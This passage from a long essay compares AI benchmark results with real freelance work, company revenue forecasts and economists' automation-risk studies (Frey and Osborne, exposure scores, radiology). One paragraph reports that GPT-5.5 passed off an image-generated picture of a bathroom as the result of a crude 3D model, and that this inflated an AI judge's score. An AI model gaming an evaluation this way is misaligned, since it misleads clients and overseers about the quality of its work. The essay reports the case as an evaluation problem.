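The best system, a commercial AI agent called Manus, scored 2.5%, or six projects worth $1,720 in total. Evaluators found poor quality in 46% of the AI systems' submissions and missing parts in 36%. Some videos lasted eight seconds when the client had asked for eight minutes.

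### Why the same model scored 39% and 1.7%

GPT-5 took both tests, so the gap can't come from comparing different models.

| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Unit of work | One task from a job | A whole freelance project |
| Median time for a professional | 5 hours | 11.5 hours |
| Instructions | Detailed, often saying where to find data and how to format the result | A client's brief |
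| Typical product | Document, spreadsheet or slides | 3D model, video, audio, drawing or game |
| Standard | At least as good as a professional's work, in experts' eyes | Acceptable to a client, compared with a professional's work |
| GPT-5's score | About 39% | 1.7% |

The standard of acceptance seems to have the opposite effect. An expert grading GDPval can reject a usable report because the professional's is slightly better. In a sample of GPT-5's losses, about 71% were usable or better. If that sample is typical, GPT-5 would have passed a test of whether its work was usable roughly 82% of the time.

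The context given with each task explains some of the gap. Patwardhan and colleagues also tested requests cut to 42% of their original length, which left out where to find data and how to approach the problem. GPT-5 did worse because it struggled to work this out for itself. Task length probably explains less. Models won fewer comparisons on GDPval's longer tasks, but in 2026 the Center for AI Safety found that models' success on the Index did not fall as projects got longer.

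The kind of product probably matters most. Even in 2025, AI did well on the Index's written reports, logos, sound effects and charts made with code. It did badly where it had to operate professional software and look critically at the result, as in architecture and game design. The researchers had also left out content writing, which was some of the freelance work AI was best at, because AI could already do many of those projects. GDPval, however, included many documents. Neither score estimated the share of remote work that AI could do.

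### From 2.5% to 41.3% in thirteen months

GDPval scores kept rising after the first results. In December 2025, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.2 won or tied about 71% of its comparisons. Scale AI's *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* lists the same model at 2.5%, no better than Manus. Scores on the Index then caught up quickly.

| System | Result published | Automation rate |
|---|---|---|
| Manus | October 2025 | 2.5% |
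| Claude Opus 4.6 | First half of 2026 | 4.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | July 2026 | 8.3% |
| Claude Fable 5 | July 2026 | 15.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | November 2026 | 20.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 41.3% |

The November scores come from Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. It also reports 17.9% for the previous version, Fable 5.1, so a single update more than doubled the score.

The rise came from changes to the test setup as well as better models. The first tests allowed an AI at most $30 of computing per project. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, by July the limit was $50, or $150 for Fable 5, with up to 24 hours per project and more than 30 professional applications. A second AI agent criticised each draft as a demanding client would, and the first agent revised it. Fable 5's score is slightly uncertain because US export controls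 interrupted its evaluation after 218 projects. According to 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese news report, its score would be 14.6% if all the remaining projects were counted as failures.

The Center for AI Safety also tried using an AI judge to save money. After calibration on older models, the judge ranked new models in about the right order, but it gave GPT-5.5 a score of 17.9% when people gave it 6.3%. In one project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake a realistic picture of a bathroom, while its actual 3D model was crude. Catching this required opening the 3D model in the right software, which AI agents are still bad at.

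Many people drew the wrong conclusion from the early scores, which were weak evidence about when AI would be able to do much of this work. A score near zero was likely whether that was one year or ten years away. United Nations University's *Beyond the Hype* presented the 2.5% result as a check on exaggerated claims about AI and remote work. In mid-2026, HCAMag's *Your AI agent isn't as capable as you think, research finds* noted that the best score was still below 5% and had "barely moved". Both were right about what AI could do at the time.

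One reason for the sudden rise is that a single bad part can make a whole project fail. Suppose a project has ten parts, all of which must be good enough, and the AI is equally likely to succeed at each. To complete 2.5% of projects, it then needs a 69% chance of success on each part. It needs 83% to complete 15.8% of projects, and 92% to complete 41.3%. Steady improvement on the parts can therefore look like a long period of failure followed by a jump.

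Mazeika and colleagues also measured partial progress, which was a better early sign of improvement than the automation rate. Evaluators compared pairs of AI submissions and judged which was closer to acceptable. In October 2025, these comparisons already showed newer models steadily improving, though almost all submissions still failed.

The July results also helped predict the November score. The odds of completing a project had risen about sevenfold in eight months, from 1:39 to about 1:5. At the same pace, they would have risen by a factor of about 2.7 in the next four months, giving a completion rate of 34% in November. That forecast would have been a little low, but much closer than assuming the rate would stay near 16%. So the Index gave about four months' warning of the later score once its results were clearly above zero, but very little warning before that.

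AI still has trouble with work that requires it to gather context. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes testing AI on tasks that Epoch AI's staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects. These tasks also require models to use tools and deal with the complexity of the staff's real work. Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored 65% on average against Epoch's grading criteria. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports a later test of six models, including Fable 5.2, in which none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

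This is compatible with a score of 41.3% on the Index, since a freelance project comes with a complete brief and its own files. Work that meets 65% of the criteria can also still need a lot of fixing. Epoch's test is more useful to an employer deciding whether to replace a member of staff, and the Index to a client deciding whether to hire a freelancer.

### Forecasts of scores and revenue

These results can be compared with AI companies' revenue, which reflects what customers will pay. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) describes a survey that the AI Digest and the AI Futures Project ran at the end of 2024. It asked 421 respondents to forecast AI companies' revenue, OpenAI's risk ratings, public concern about AI, and scores on five benchmarks in AI research, programming, hacking, computer use and mathematics for the end of 2025.

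The revenue question was about the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, meaning a month's revenue multiplied by 12. The organisers left out companies such as Google and Microsoft because it is hard to separate their AI income from sales of older products, or to tell how much of it is due to their existing customer base.

AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that the combined forecast was about right on the benchmarks, too low on revenue and too high on public concern. About two-thirds of the forecasters on the leaderboard had some help with the benchmarks, because they answered after OpenAI announced its o3 model. The median FrontierMath forecast from before the announcement was out of date by the end of 2024. People who expected human-level AI by 2030 did about as well overall as those who expected it later.

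Ajeya Cotra's forecasts had a similar pattern. She wrote on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, that she had expected too much progress on almost every benchmark. But she predicted annualised revenue of $17 billion for December 2025, and the organisers put the actual figure at $30.5 billion. Part of the error may have come from the survey's starting figure. It gave revenue at the end of 2024 as about $4.5 billion, but a friend of hers found about $6.4 billion. The same growth from $6.4 billion would have led her to predict $24 billion, which is still too low.

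These results contradict the common view that AI does well on benchmarks but disappoints in practice. In 2025, people who forecast the benchmarks fairly well underestimated how much customers would spend.

Cotra forecast annualised revenue of $110 billion for December 2026, with a 20% chance of less than $60 billion and a 20% chance of more than $300 billion. Her central forecast is about 3.6 times the December 2025 figure. If revenue grew as fast in 2026 as it did in 2025, it would reach about $207 billion based on the survey's starting figure for 2024, or about $145 billion based on her friend's. Her forecast may therefore be too low again.

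### What the revenue pays for

Customers usually pay AI companies for a subscription or for the amount of text a model processes, whether or not they can use the result. Some customers are companies that want to try AI before their competitors do, or startups spending their investors' money, so some of the revenue comes from people who expect AI to be useful later. Revenue is still better evidence of useful work than spending on chips and data centres, because the customer at least gets to use the product.

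Revenue can also understate how much work AI does. Suppose a client gives all 240 projects in the Index to an AI at $150 each. The AI completes 41.3% of them, and these are worth the same on average as the rest. The AI company receives $36,000, including about $21,000 for failed attempts, and freelancers lose about $59,000 of work. If competition then cuts the price of an attempt to $50, the company receives only $12,000, but the freelancers' loss is unchanged.

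Mazeika and colleagues proposed a measure called "autoflation" that avoids both problems. It is the percentage by which AI reduces the cost of the whole set of projects when each is done in the cheapest way that produces acceptable work. It was close to zero in October 2025. But it can overstate a client's savings because it leaves out the cost of failed attempts and of checking the work.

Most of the revenue in 2025 cannot have come from AI completing whole projects like those in the Index, because the best agents completed only a few percent of those projects when the three companies' revenue was running at $30.5 billion a year. Customers were mostly paying for help with parts of a job, which GDPval measures better. It may be relevant that o4-mini, o3 and GPT-5, all released in 2025, were the first OpenAI models in the GDPval study to pass the 28% needed to save experts time. The Index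 was a poor predictor of revenue but could be a better predictor of lost freelance work, since a client who gets a finished product from AI doesn't need to hire anyone.

Customer retention would help separate useful work from experiments, because a company that tried AI out of curiosity should be much more likely to cancel after a year than one that relies on it every day. Retention is hard to infer from rapid revenue growth. On the survey's figures, the customers the three companies had at the end of 2024 were then spending only $4.5 billion a year. If all of them had left during 2025, revenue from new customers could easily have hidden the loss.

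Evidence on replaced labour is more direct but still hard to interpret. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a study with Upwork published in November 2026, found that as AI use grew, clients asked for AI in more kinds of freelance work and combined tasks in new ways. AI-related projects also had larger budgets and involved more hours. This suggests that AI is creating some freelance work as well as replacing some. But both companies benefit from that conclusion, and larger budgets for posted projects don't show how many projects clients have stopped posting, as they might when they can get a logo from ChatGPT.

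## Economists' task lists and what happened to the jobs

Labour economists listed the tasks that are hard for machines long before anyone tested AI on freelance projects. Their task approach treats a job as a bundle of tasks. A machine may take over some of them and make others more valuable, so employment in an occupation can rise even when a machine does part of the work well. Cash machines, for example, took over many of a bank teller's tasks but could not do all of them.

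### Routine and non-routine work

In *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change*, Autor, Levy and Murnane (2003) called a task routine if a machine can do it by following explicit rules, as in bookkeeping or monitoring the temperature of a steel line. They called a task non-routine if nobody understands its rules well enough to program them. Their examples were driving through city traffic and reading the handwriting on a cheque, and they also included creative work, general problem-solving and complex communication. The idea draws on Polanyi's point that people know more than they can tell, as does the data version of Moravec's paradox.

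These are very nearly the skeptics' hard tasks. Marcus's cook and novel reader need the same flexibility and common sense, and Kapor also thought machines would lack what people never write down. The economists set no dates, however, because they mainly wanted to explain the past. In their model, output *Q* depends on routine labour *R*, computers *C* and non-routine labour *N*:

$$Q = (R + C)^{1-\beta} N^{\beta}$$

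Computers replace routine workers one for one, but make non-routine workers more productive. If β is one half, doubling the amount of routine work done raises both output and the value of an extra hour of non-routine work by 41%.

The model fitted the computer age well. Autor and colleagues found that routine work in the United States had declined since the 1970s, mostly in the industries that were adopting computers fastest. They calculated that this could explain 60% of the shift in demand towards college graduates between 1970 and 1998. But their two everyday examples of non-routine work were driving and reading handwriting. Within ten years, Google's cars were driving themselves in traffic and software could read much handwriting.

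### Frey and Osborne's 47%

Frey and Osborne concluded in *The Future of Employment* (2013) that machines could learn almost any non-routine task, given enough data, unless it involved one of three "bottlenecks". These were perception and manipulation, such as handling irregular objects in a cluttered home; creative intelligence; and social intelligence, which includes negotiating, persuading and caring for people.

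To turn this into numbers, they and a group of machine-learning researchers picked the 70 occupations they felt surest about. They labelled an occupation 1 if they thought computer-controlled equipment could do all of its tasks, given enough data, and 0 otherwise. They then took nine ratings for each occupation from O\*NET, a US government database of what jobs involve. Three ratings covered perception and manipulation (finger dexterity, manual dexterity and cramped workspaces), two covered creativity, and four covered social skills.

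A statistical classifier learned how the labels depended on the nine ratings, then estimated a probability of automation for each of the 702 occupations, including the original 70. Its estimates sometimes differed sharply from the researchers' labels. For example, they had labelled waiters 0, but the classifier estimated 94%. Occupations above 70%, which counted as high risk, employed 47% of American workers.

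When trained on half of the labels and tested on the rest, the classifier ranked a job labelled 1 above a job labelled 0 about 89% of the time. This shows that the labels were consistent with the ratings, but it doesn't show that they were correct. Physical skill did little to lower a job's estimated risk. High-risk jobs on average required more manual dexterity than low-risk ones (36 against 22 on the rating scale) but far less originality (32 against 51). The 47% estimate therefore relied heavily on the assumption that creative and social work would be the last to be automated.

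Frey and Osborne wrote that these jobs could be automated "perhaps" within a decade or two, and they did not try to estimate how many actually would be. Many headlines left out these qualifications.

### Exposure to language models

*GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023) gives jobs *exposure scores*, which estimate how much of the work a language model could speed up, whether or not it replaces anyone. Human raters and GPT-4 applied the same basic rule to the tasks and activities in O\*NET. A task is directly exposed if a chatbot would at least halve the time it takes, with no loss of quality. It is indirectly exposed if that would require extra software built on the model, such as a tool for searching a company's files.

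Suppose a job has ten equally important tasks, of which two are directly exposed and four indirectly. Its score is 20% if only direct exposure counts and 60% if both kinds count in full. The paper's main measure gives indirect exposure half weight, so the job scores 40%. On this measure, about 80% of US workers had at least a tenth of their tasks exposed, and 19% had at least half.

The raters knew language models well but mostly didn't work in the occupations they were judging. They also had to imagine a model that could take in only 2,000 words at a time, a limit that was soon out of date.

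### A dishwasher and a mathematician

The two methods give different results for dishwashing, which skeptics have repeatedly chosen as a task for robots. Frey and Osborne's group thought a machine could do the whole job and labelled it 1. The classifier gave it a 77% probability of being automatable, since it needs little originality or persuasion. Under the exposure rule, dishwashers have no exposure, because a language model wouldn't halve the time it takes to scrub a pan or stack plates, even with extra software.

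The scores are reversed for mathematicians. The classifier gave them less than 5% because their work is so original, while the human raters thought a language model with suitable software could speed up all their tasks.

| Occupation | Probability of automation (Frey and Osborne) | Tasks exposed, counting both kinds in full (Eloundou and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Short-order cooks | 94% | None |
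| Dishwashers | 77% | None |
| Power-line installers | 10% | None |
| Mathematicians | 5% | 100% |
| Writers and authors | 4% | 100% |
| Tax preparers | 99% | 100% |

A job's probability of automation is an estimate of whether any machine will eventually replace the worker, while its exposure is an estimate of whether language software will soon save the worker time. Both can be right even when they disagree about a job, but someone choosing a career would then draw opposite conclusions from them. Across all occupations, Eloundou and colleagues found that jobs with a higher probability of automation had slightly lower exposure when other measures were held constant.

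Frey and Osborne gave restaurant cooks a 96% chance of automation and cooks in private households 30%. This difference makes Marcus's choice of cooking in an arbitrary kitchen as a hard task look sensible.

### Employment after 2013

Insurance underwriters had one of the highest probabilities of automation, 99%, and recreational therapists had the lowest. ITIF (2022), a Washington technology think tank, found that by the end of 2021 the number of underwriters had grown by 16.4% while the number of recreational therapists had fallen by 8.9%. Overall, higher-risk jobs tended to grow less, but the relationship was weak. The correlation between risk and job growth had a magnitude of 0.26, so the scores accounted for only about 7% of the variation in growth.

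*Behind the headline number* tested the predictions against US employment from 2013 to 2018 and found similarly disappointing results. It also criticised the hand labels, because the whole calculation depends on a few people's judgment that particular jobs were fully automatable.

In *Rethinking Automation Risk*, Broady, Dunson and Barr (2026) compared two measures with changes in employment and wages from 2019 to 2024. Jobs that Frey and Osborne had rated high or moderate risk had weaker employment than low-risk jobs, though wages rose in all three groups. The second measure was based on what people actually used Microsoft's Copilot assistant for. Employment and wages both grew in the occupations where, by this measure, AI seemed most applicable.

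The older scores therefore got the direction right. But the pandemic came in the middle of this period and hit restaurants and shops hard, many of whose jobs were on the high-risk list. Most of the period also came before ChatGPT, so the growth in AI-applicable jobs is weak evidence of how better models will affect them.

### Who uses AI

Exposure scores have done much better at predicting who uses AI. The Anthropic Economic Index matches conversations with Claude to O\*NET tasks. In its first report, in February 2025, computer and mathematical occupations accounted for 37% of conversations, although they employ only about 3% of US workers. Farming, fishing and forestry accounted for 0.1%. According to Broady and colleagues, writing, editing, programming, sales and customer service also rank near the top in the Copilot data, and Frey and Osborne had considered many of these jobs fairly safe.

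Anthropic's economists reported a more direct test in March 2026. They found that about 97% of the work tasks people brought to Claude were ones that Eloundou and colleagues had rated as exposed, compared with only about half of all tasks. The test was fairly easy to pass, because people can't use a chatbot for physical tasks such as mopping a floor. The economists found no systematic rise in unemployment among the most exposed workers since late 2022, though they saw tentative signs that employers were hiring fewer young people into exposed jobs.

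### Young workers in exposed jobs

The best-known evidence of lost jobs concerns people at the start of their careers. In 2025 Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen used records from ADP, the largest US payroll company, to track employment by age and occupation. After generative AI came into wide use, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by 13% relative to less exposed occupations. Older workers in the same occupations saw little effect. The comparison allowed for shocks that hit a whole firm, so a bad year at a few technology companies can't easily explain the drop.

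Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, also cite studies that complicate this finding. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard found similar declines among young workers in Denmark, but these were not strongly linked to whether a firm had adopted generative AI. If AI were replacing these workers, one would expect the firms using it to show the largest declines. Davis (2026) found that employment in US sectors highly exposed to AI had lagged since late 2022 but that wages there had not fallen. Martha Gimbel and colleagues found that the mix of occupations had hardly changed.

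Most of these results can be reconciled. If people aged 22 to 25 make up 7% of an occupation, a 13% fall in their number reduces its total employment by less than 1%, which would barely show in national figures. The Danish result is harder to reconcile. Interest rates rose and the technology hiring boom ended at about the time ChatGPT appeared, and both would hurt young programmers most. Firms might also hire fewer beginners because they expect to use AI later, so hiring might not track current adoption. AI has probably eliminated some jobs for young people, but the 13% figure is not a reliable measure of how many.

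### Hinton and the radiologists

Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, made a much more confident forecast about radiology. In 2016 he told an audience in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists. He thought it was obvious that deep learning would outperform them within five years, though he allowed that it might take ten. Hinton was an AI enthusiast, and the skill he had in mind, labeling images correctly, resembled a benchmark task. Benchmark scores soon seemed to support him. In 2017 a Stanford system called CheXNet beat a small panel of radiologists at spotting pneumonia in a set of chest X-rays.

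Hospitals kept hiring radiologists. In 2025 the Mayo Clinic employed more than 400, 55% more than in 2016, and US training programmes offered a record 1,208 places in diagnostic radiology. Hinton said that year that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only reading images.

Reading images is only part of the job. In one study, it took up about 36% of radiologists' time, with much of the rest going on supervising scans, teaching, and talking to patients and other doctors. If AI halved the reading time and changed nothing else, a radiologist would save 18% of the working day and could handle

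$$\frac{1}{1 - 0.18} \approx 1.22$$

times as many patients. Hospitals that wanted 30% more scans would still need more radiologists. The early systems also covered only a few conditions each, and hospitals and regulators generally wanted a doctor to sign off on the result.

Hinton was largely right that AI would learn to read images, but he misjudged what that would mean for radiologists. Frey and Osborne's estimate that physicians had a 0.4% chance of automation would have been a better guide for a medical student in 2016.

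### Which assumptions about hard tasks held

The record on the tasks themselves is less kind to the economists.

| Task thought to be hard | Named by | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Driving through city traffic | Autor and colleagues | Paid driverless taxis in some cities, with remote help |
| Reading handwriting | Autor and colleagues | Largely solved |
| Handling irregular objects in a cluttered home | Frey and Osborne | Works in demonstrations, not yet reliable |
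| Original work in mathematics | Frey and Osborne | AI has solved famous open problems |
| Passing as human in conversation | Frey and Osborne | Done in five-minute tests, not in long ones |
| Caring for people in person | Frey and Osborne | People still do nearly all of it |

The physical bottleneck has held up best, although it had little effect on the 47% estimate. Broady and colleagues argue that it too is easing, and cite a four-legged robot that plays badminton and a humanoid that recovers when it drops something. These are real advances, but so far they are only demonstrations.

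Frey and Osborne thought the main obstacle to automating creative work was that nobody could state human values clearly enough to program them. Erdil argues that deep learning disproved this way of thinking, because a model can learn a task without anyone understanding how it does it. That is a little unfair, because Frey and Osborne put a lot of weight on learning from data, but they did expect machines to need an explicit measure of success. Language models instead learned from examples much of what makes a joke or an essay good. In a 2024 study that Broady and colleagues cite, people rated jokes by an early version of ChatGPT as at least as funny as human ones. Frey and Osborne's assumption has so far failed only for everyday creative work, since AI still cannot write prize-worthy books.

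Eloundou and colleagues wrongly found that jobs requiring scientific skill and critical thinking were less exposed to the AI models of the time. Erdil objected in March 2025 that his version of Moravec's paradox implied the opposite, and AI's results in mathematics in 2026 support him.

### What forecasters expect for the economy

Some economists have used exposure scores to forecast growth. Daron Acemoglu started from the finding that about 20% of US tasks, weighted by wages, were exposed. As Erdil explains, he then assumed that automating 23% of these would pay and would cut their total cost by about 15%:

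$$0.20 \times 0.23 \times 0.15 \approx 0.7\%$$

That is the gain over a decade, or about 0.07 percentage points a year. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel used the same exposure scores with other assumptions and got 0.5 to 1.3 points a year, at least seven times as much. Exposure scores are therefore of very little use for predicting the gain without assumptions about adoption and cost. Erdil mainly objects that the original calculation allows for AI getting cheaper, but not for it doing tasks it couldn't do in 2023.

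Karger and colleagues asked people what would happen under three scenarios for AI capability in 2030. Between October 2025 and February 2026, they surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts from industry and policy, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. In the slow scenario, AI can do half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person a day, and robots can unload dishwashers in some homes. In the moderate scenario, robots do the dishes as quickly as people. In the rapid scenario, AI beats people at most mental and physical tasks, writes Pulitzer-calibre books and helps out in any home or factory. On average, the economists gave the slow scenario a 39% probability, the moderate one 47% and the rapid one 14%.

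The table shows median forecasts for the United States around 2050. Participation is the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one, and it was 62.6% in early 2025.

| Group | Annual growth, overall forecast | Annual growth, rapid AI | Participation, overall forecast | Participation, rapid AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.5% | 58.3% | 55.0% |
| AI experts | 3.0% | 5.3% | 60.0% | 54.0% |
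| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 4.0% | 58.2% | 54.6% |
| General public | 2.8% | 4.5% | 60.0% | 57.7% |

An ageing population accounts for part of the fall in participation. Economists expect a rate of 59.2% in the slow scenario, and rapid AI would lower it by a further 4.2 points. That is about 11 million of roughly 270 million adults, which the paper rounds to 10 million. The economists expect only modest growth, mainly because new technologies such as electricity took decades to spread. They are much less sure about the rapid scenario than their medians suggest, and put the chance of participation below 45% at roughly one in seven. Only a small fraction of the nearly 4,900 experts invited took part, so the sample may not be typical.

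Most of the experts' disagreement was about what very capable AI would do to the economy, not about how soon it would arrive. If that is right, even a perfect test of AI's abilities, whether a benchmark or a skeptic's task, would not resolve most of the disagreement.

The economists also ranked occupations by expected job growth up to 2030, and their rankings were unrelated to Eloundou and colleagues' exposure scores. They expected growth in personal care and health, and decline among keyboard clerks and machine operators, much as Frey and Osborne might have. In the rapid AI scenario, they thought skilled trades and industrial jobs would shrink from about 13% of the labour force to 8% by 2050, while office and professional jobs would stay near 20%. That makes sense given the scenario's assumption that robots can work in any home or factory. But none of the scenarios includes AI that proves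 famous theorems while robots still struggle with housework, which is closer to how things stood at the end of 2026.

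## Why the two kinds of task come apart

By the end of 2026, AI had helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, but nobody could buy a robot that would reliably wash dishes in an unfamiliar kitchen. Robots' poor dexterity explains part of that gap, but it can't explain why AI still hasn't written a prize-worthy novel, or why Cotra could find no clear case of AI organising a child's party. Another cause is how people choose the tasks.

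### Picking failures and picking successes

Skeptics choose tasks that AI can't do yet, while companies that want to show their new models are better report tests on which scores are rising. Suppose an AI can do 60 of 100 tasks this year and 80 next year. A skeptic who picks five current failures each year will report a score of zero both times. A company that picks five of the 20 newly learned tasks will report a rise from zero to 100%. Both reports are accurate, but neither shows the overall change from 60% to 80%.

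The first score on a skeptic's new test is almost no evidence about AI, because the skeptic chose the test so that AI would score low. How fast the score rises afterwards is much more informative.

But selection can't be the whole explanation, although Narayanan's similar argument about which tasks researchers discuss might suggest it is. Barnett and Besiroglu chose their text-based and physical items on the same day, yet AI met only text-based ones.

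### ARC-AGI, a skeptic's formal test

François Chollet, then an engineer at Google, published a set of puzzles called ARC (later ARC-AGI) in 2019. He argued that a system's skill at a task shows little about its intelligence if it has had unlimited practice, and that how efficiently it learns something new is a better measure. Each puzzle has a different rule, shown through a few pairs of coloured grids. The test-taker has to work out how the rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Two people who tried the hidden puzzles scored 97% and 98%.

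The series is useful here because a skeptic wrote it, but its tasks don't require a body and a program scores them. Unlike the companies' models, the competition entries in the table had to run offline on limited hardware.

| Date | Version | System | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 1 | Best competition entry | 20% |
| 2020 | 1 | GPT-3 | 0% |
| 2024 | 1 | Best competition entry | 53% |
| 2024 | 1 | GPT-4o | 5% |
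| December 2024 | 1 | Preview of OpenAI's o3 | 75.7%, or 87.5% with far more computing |
| Late 2025 | 2 | Best competition entry | 24% |
| Early 2026 | 2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 69% |
| March 2026 | 3 | Leading models | Below 1% |
| September 2026 | 3 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the setup |
| December 2026 | 2 | Best competition entry | 91.25% |

From 2020 to 2024, ARC was a poor predictor of the economic value of language models. GPT-4 scored close to zero on it, yet got an A on Caplan's midterm and had many paying users. Chollet was probably right that these models could not work out unfamiliar rules, but customers still found many uses for them.

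The jump in ARC scores in December 2024 was a real warning. In ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), Chollet wrote that o3 could adapt to new tasks as no earlier GPT model could, and that "all intuition about AI capabilities" would need updating. He also noted that o3 cost at least $26 per puzzle, compared with about $5 for a person. AI systems reached Olympiad gold seven months later, and AI coding agents spread during 2025. The ARC Prize Foundation, which now runs the tests, argues in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) that ARC was the only benchmark at the time to identify this change precisely. That gives ARC too much credit, because OpenAI's previous reasoning model had already passed 90% on MATH in September, and the company announced o3's FrontierMath score on the same day as its ARC score.

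Version 2, released in March 2025, has puzzles that take people about 300 seconds instead of 30. Scores on it rose while coding agents were already spreading, so they confirmed the change more than they predicted it.

The early scores on version 3, the games without instructions, were misleading. In March 2026 people could solve all the games, while leading models scored below 1%. Two months later AI resolved the unit distance conjecture. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes the company's surprise that GPT-5.6 Sol did badly at the games even though it had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, another long-standing problem. The standard setup discarded much of the model's reasoning between moves. When OpenAI let the model keep its reasoning and compress long histories, Sol finished all six levels of a game in which no leading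 model had got past the first level.

The setup still affected the scores of later models. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% when it could keep its reasoning and 70.3% in the standard setup, where Claude Fable 5.2 led with 81.2%. The standard setup makes it easier to compare companies, but the setup that keeps reasoning is more relevant to a forecast because customers can turn on the same settings.

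ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported a near-perfect score only five days before the Navier–Stokes result, too late to be useful for predicting it. The score also did not mean that AI could do most jobs, because Astra completed only 20.8% of the projects in the Remote Labor Index.

How long each version lasted is more informative than any single score. Version 1 lasted five years, and version 3 lasted less than six months in the more generous setup. Chollet has said that AGI will have arrived when no one can create tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. Faisal reports that a fourth version, about inventing new ideas, is due in early 2027. AI will almost certainly do badly on it at first, because each new version is designed to be hard for current AI.

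### Tasks that a program can check

Laboratories also train models on tasks they can score, since reinforcement learning needs a grader to identify successful attempts. If a model solves 1% of a set of problems, 1,000 attempts produce about ten good answers to learn from. A program can pick them out in minutes, but an expert would need about 1,800 hours at 109 minutes per attempt, the review time in the GDPval study.

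An unreliable grader causes a different problem. If it accepts all ten right answers and 5% of about 1,000 wrong ones, it will accept about 50 wrong answers, and the model will mostly learn mistakes.

Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) conclude in *ARC Prize 2025* that current methods can reliably automate a task if the model's training data cover the subject well and the task provides verifiable feedback. Mathematics and programming meet both conditions. They also wrote in January that machines able to adapt efficiently enough to produce paradigm-shifting innovation "remain firmly within the realm of science fiction". The Riemann proof makes that claim look overconfident, although the process was not efficient, since it took months of human guidance and 17 million lines of code.

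Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, apply the argument about checking to forecasts of explosive progress, which assume that AI will automate AI research. Most evaluations of this assumption use tasks with easily verifiable results, but a lot of research is open-ended, so good scores may be weak evidence that AI can do it. In their first test, expert reviewers "unambiguously" rejected the papers that AI agents produced. They see a growing gap between the two kinds of work.

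A rejected paper shows that AI fell short, but not that the gap is growing. Reviewers at leading conferences also reject most papers written by humans. A rough way to check whether the gap is growing is to compare a test that a program grades with one that people judge.

| | October 2025 | June to July 2026 | September to November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | 13% | 88% | Saturated |
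| Remote Labor Index | 2.5% | 15.8% | 41.3% |

The gap between the two scores grew from about 10 percentage points to 72, which supports Kapoor and colleagues' argument. It then fell below 60, but it had to shrink once the mathematics score could rise no further. Both tests also changed during the year, so the exact figures matter less than the pattern.

The Remote Labor Index is also the best evidence against treating the gap as permanent, because the odds of success on it rose about 27-fold in 13 months. Perhaps training on checkable work improves skills that open-ended work also needs. Companies can also split a project into requirements that a program can check, such as the length of a video. But they still lack a reliable automated way to judge the whole project. The Center for AI Safety's AI judge gave GPT-5.5 nearly three times the score that people did.

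### Small errors in long tasks

Most benchmark questions are short, but cooking a meal or organising a party takes many steps, and one bad step can spoil the result. If an AI succeeds at each step with probability *p*, independently of the others, it completes all *n* steps with probability $p^n$.

| Success at each step | 20 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 36% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 82% | 37% |
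| 99.9% | 98% | 90% |

When an AI's accuracy on single steps rises from 95% to 99%, its score on a benchmark of single steps rises by only four percentage points, while its success rate on 20-step tasks rises by 46. A further improvement to 99.9% would barely change the benchmark score, and might not change it at all if 1% of the official answers were wrong. But the same improvement would turn an AI that usually fails at 100-step tasks into one that usually succeeds. Progress on long tasks can therefore continue after a benchmark is saturated.

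The number of steps an AI can complete half the time is roughly 0.69 divided by its error rate per step. That is 69 steps at a 1% error rate and 138 at 0.5%. This is one reason METR's time horizon can double while scores on short questions barely change.

An AI that can correct its own mistakes is much more likely to finish a long task. Suppose it goes wrong on 5% of steps but notices and repairs four in five of its mistakes. Its effective error rate is then 1%, and its chance of completing 20 steps rises from 36% to 82%. Mistakes are much easier to repair in software than in a kitchen, where a robot can't undo breaking a plate. That helps explain why robots that completed Holson's chores 52% of the time were still far from useful in homes.

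The formula also assumes that errors are independent. Real errors tend to cluster, because an AI that misunderstands a task gets many steps wrong, while one that understands it may get them all right. For the same average error rate, clustering makes the success rate on long tasks higher than the one in the table.

AIs with the same average accuracy can also differ in consistency. Suppose two AIs each score 80% on 100 tasks. The first always solves the same 80, so a company can give the remaining 20 to people. The second has an 80% chance of solving each task, so nobody knows which results to trust, and its chance of solving a given task five times in a row is only about 33%.

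Rabanser and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measured such properties separately and found that reliability had improved noticeably less than accuracy. Even leading models gave only modestly consistent results across repeated attempts. Many also did worse when someone rephrased the instructions without changing their meaning, though most coped well with faults in their tools. Larger models were generally better at judging how likely they were to be right, but often less consistent. The study dates from February 2026, so newer models may do better. The gap between reliability and accuracy helps explain how benchmark scores could rise for years while users kept complaining about unreliability.

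### Weak links in a job

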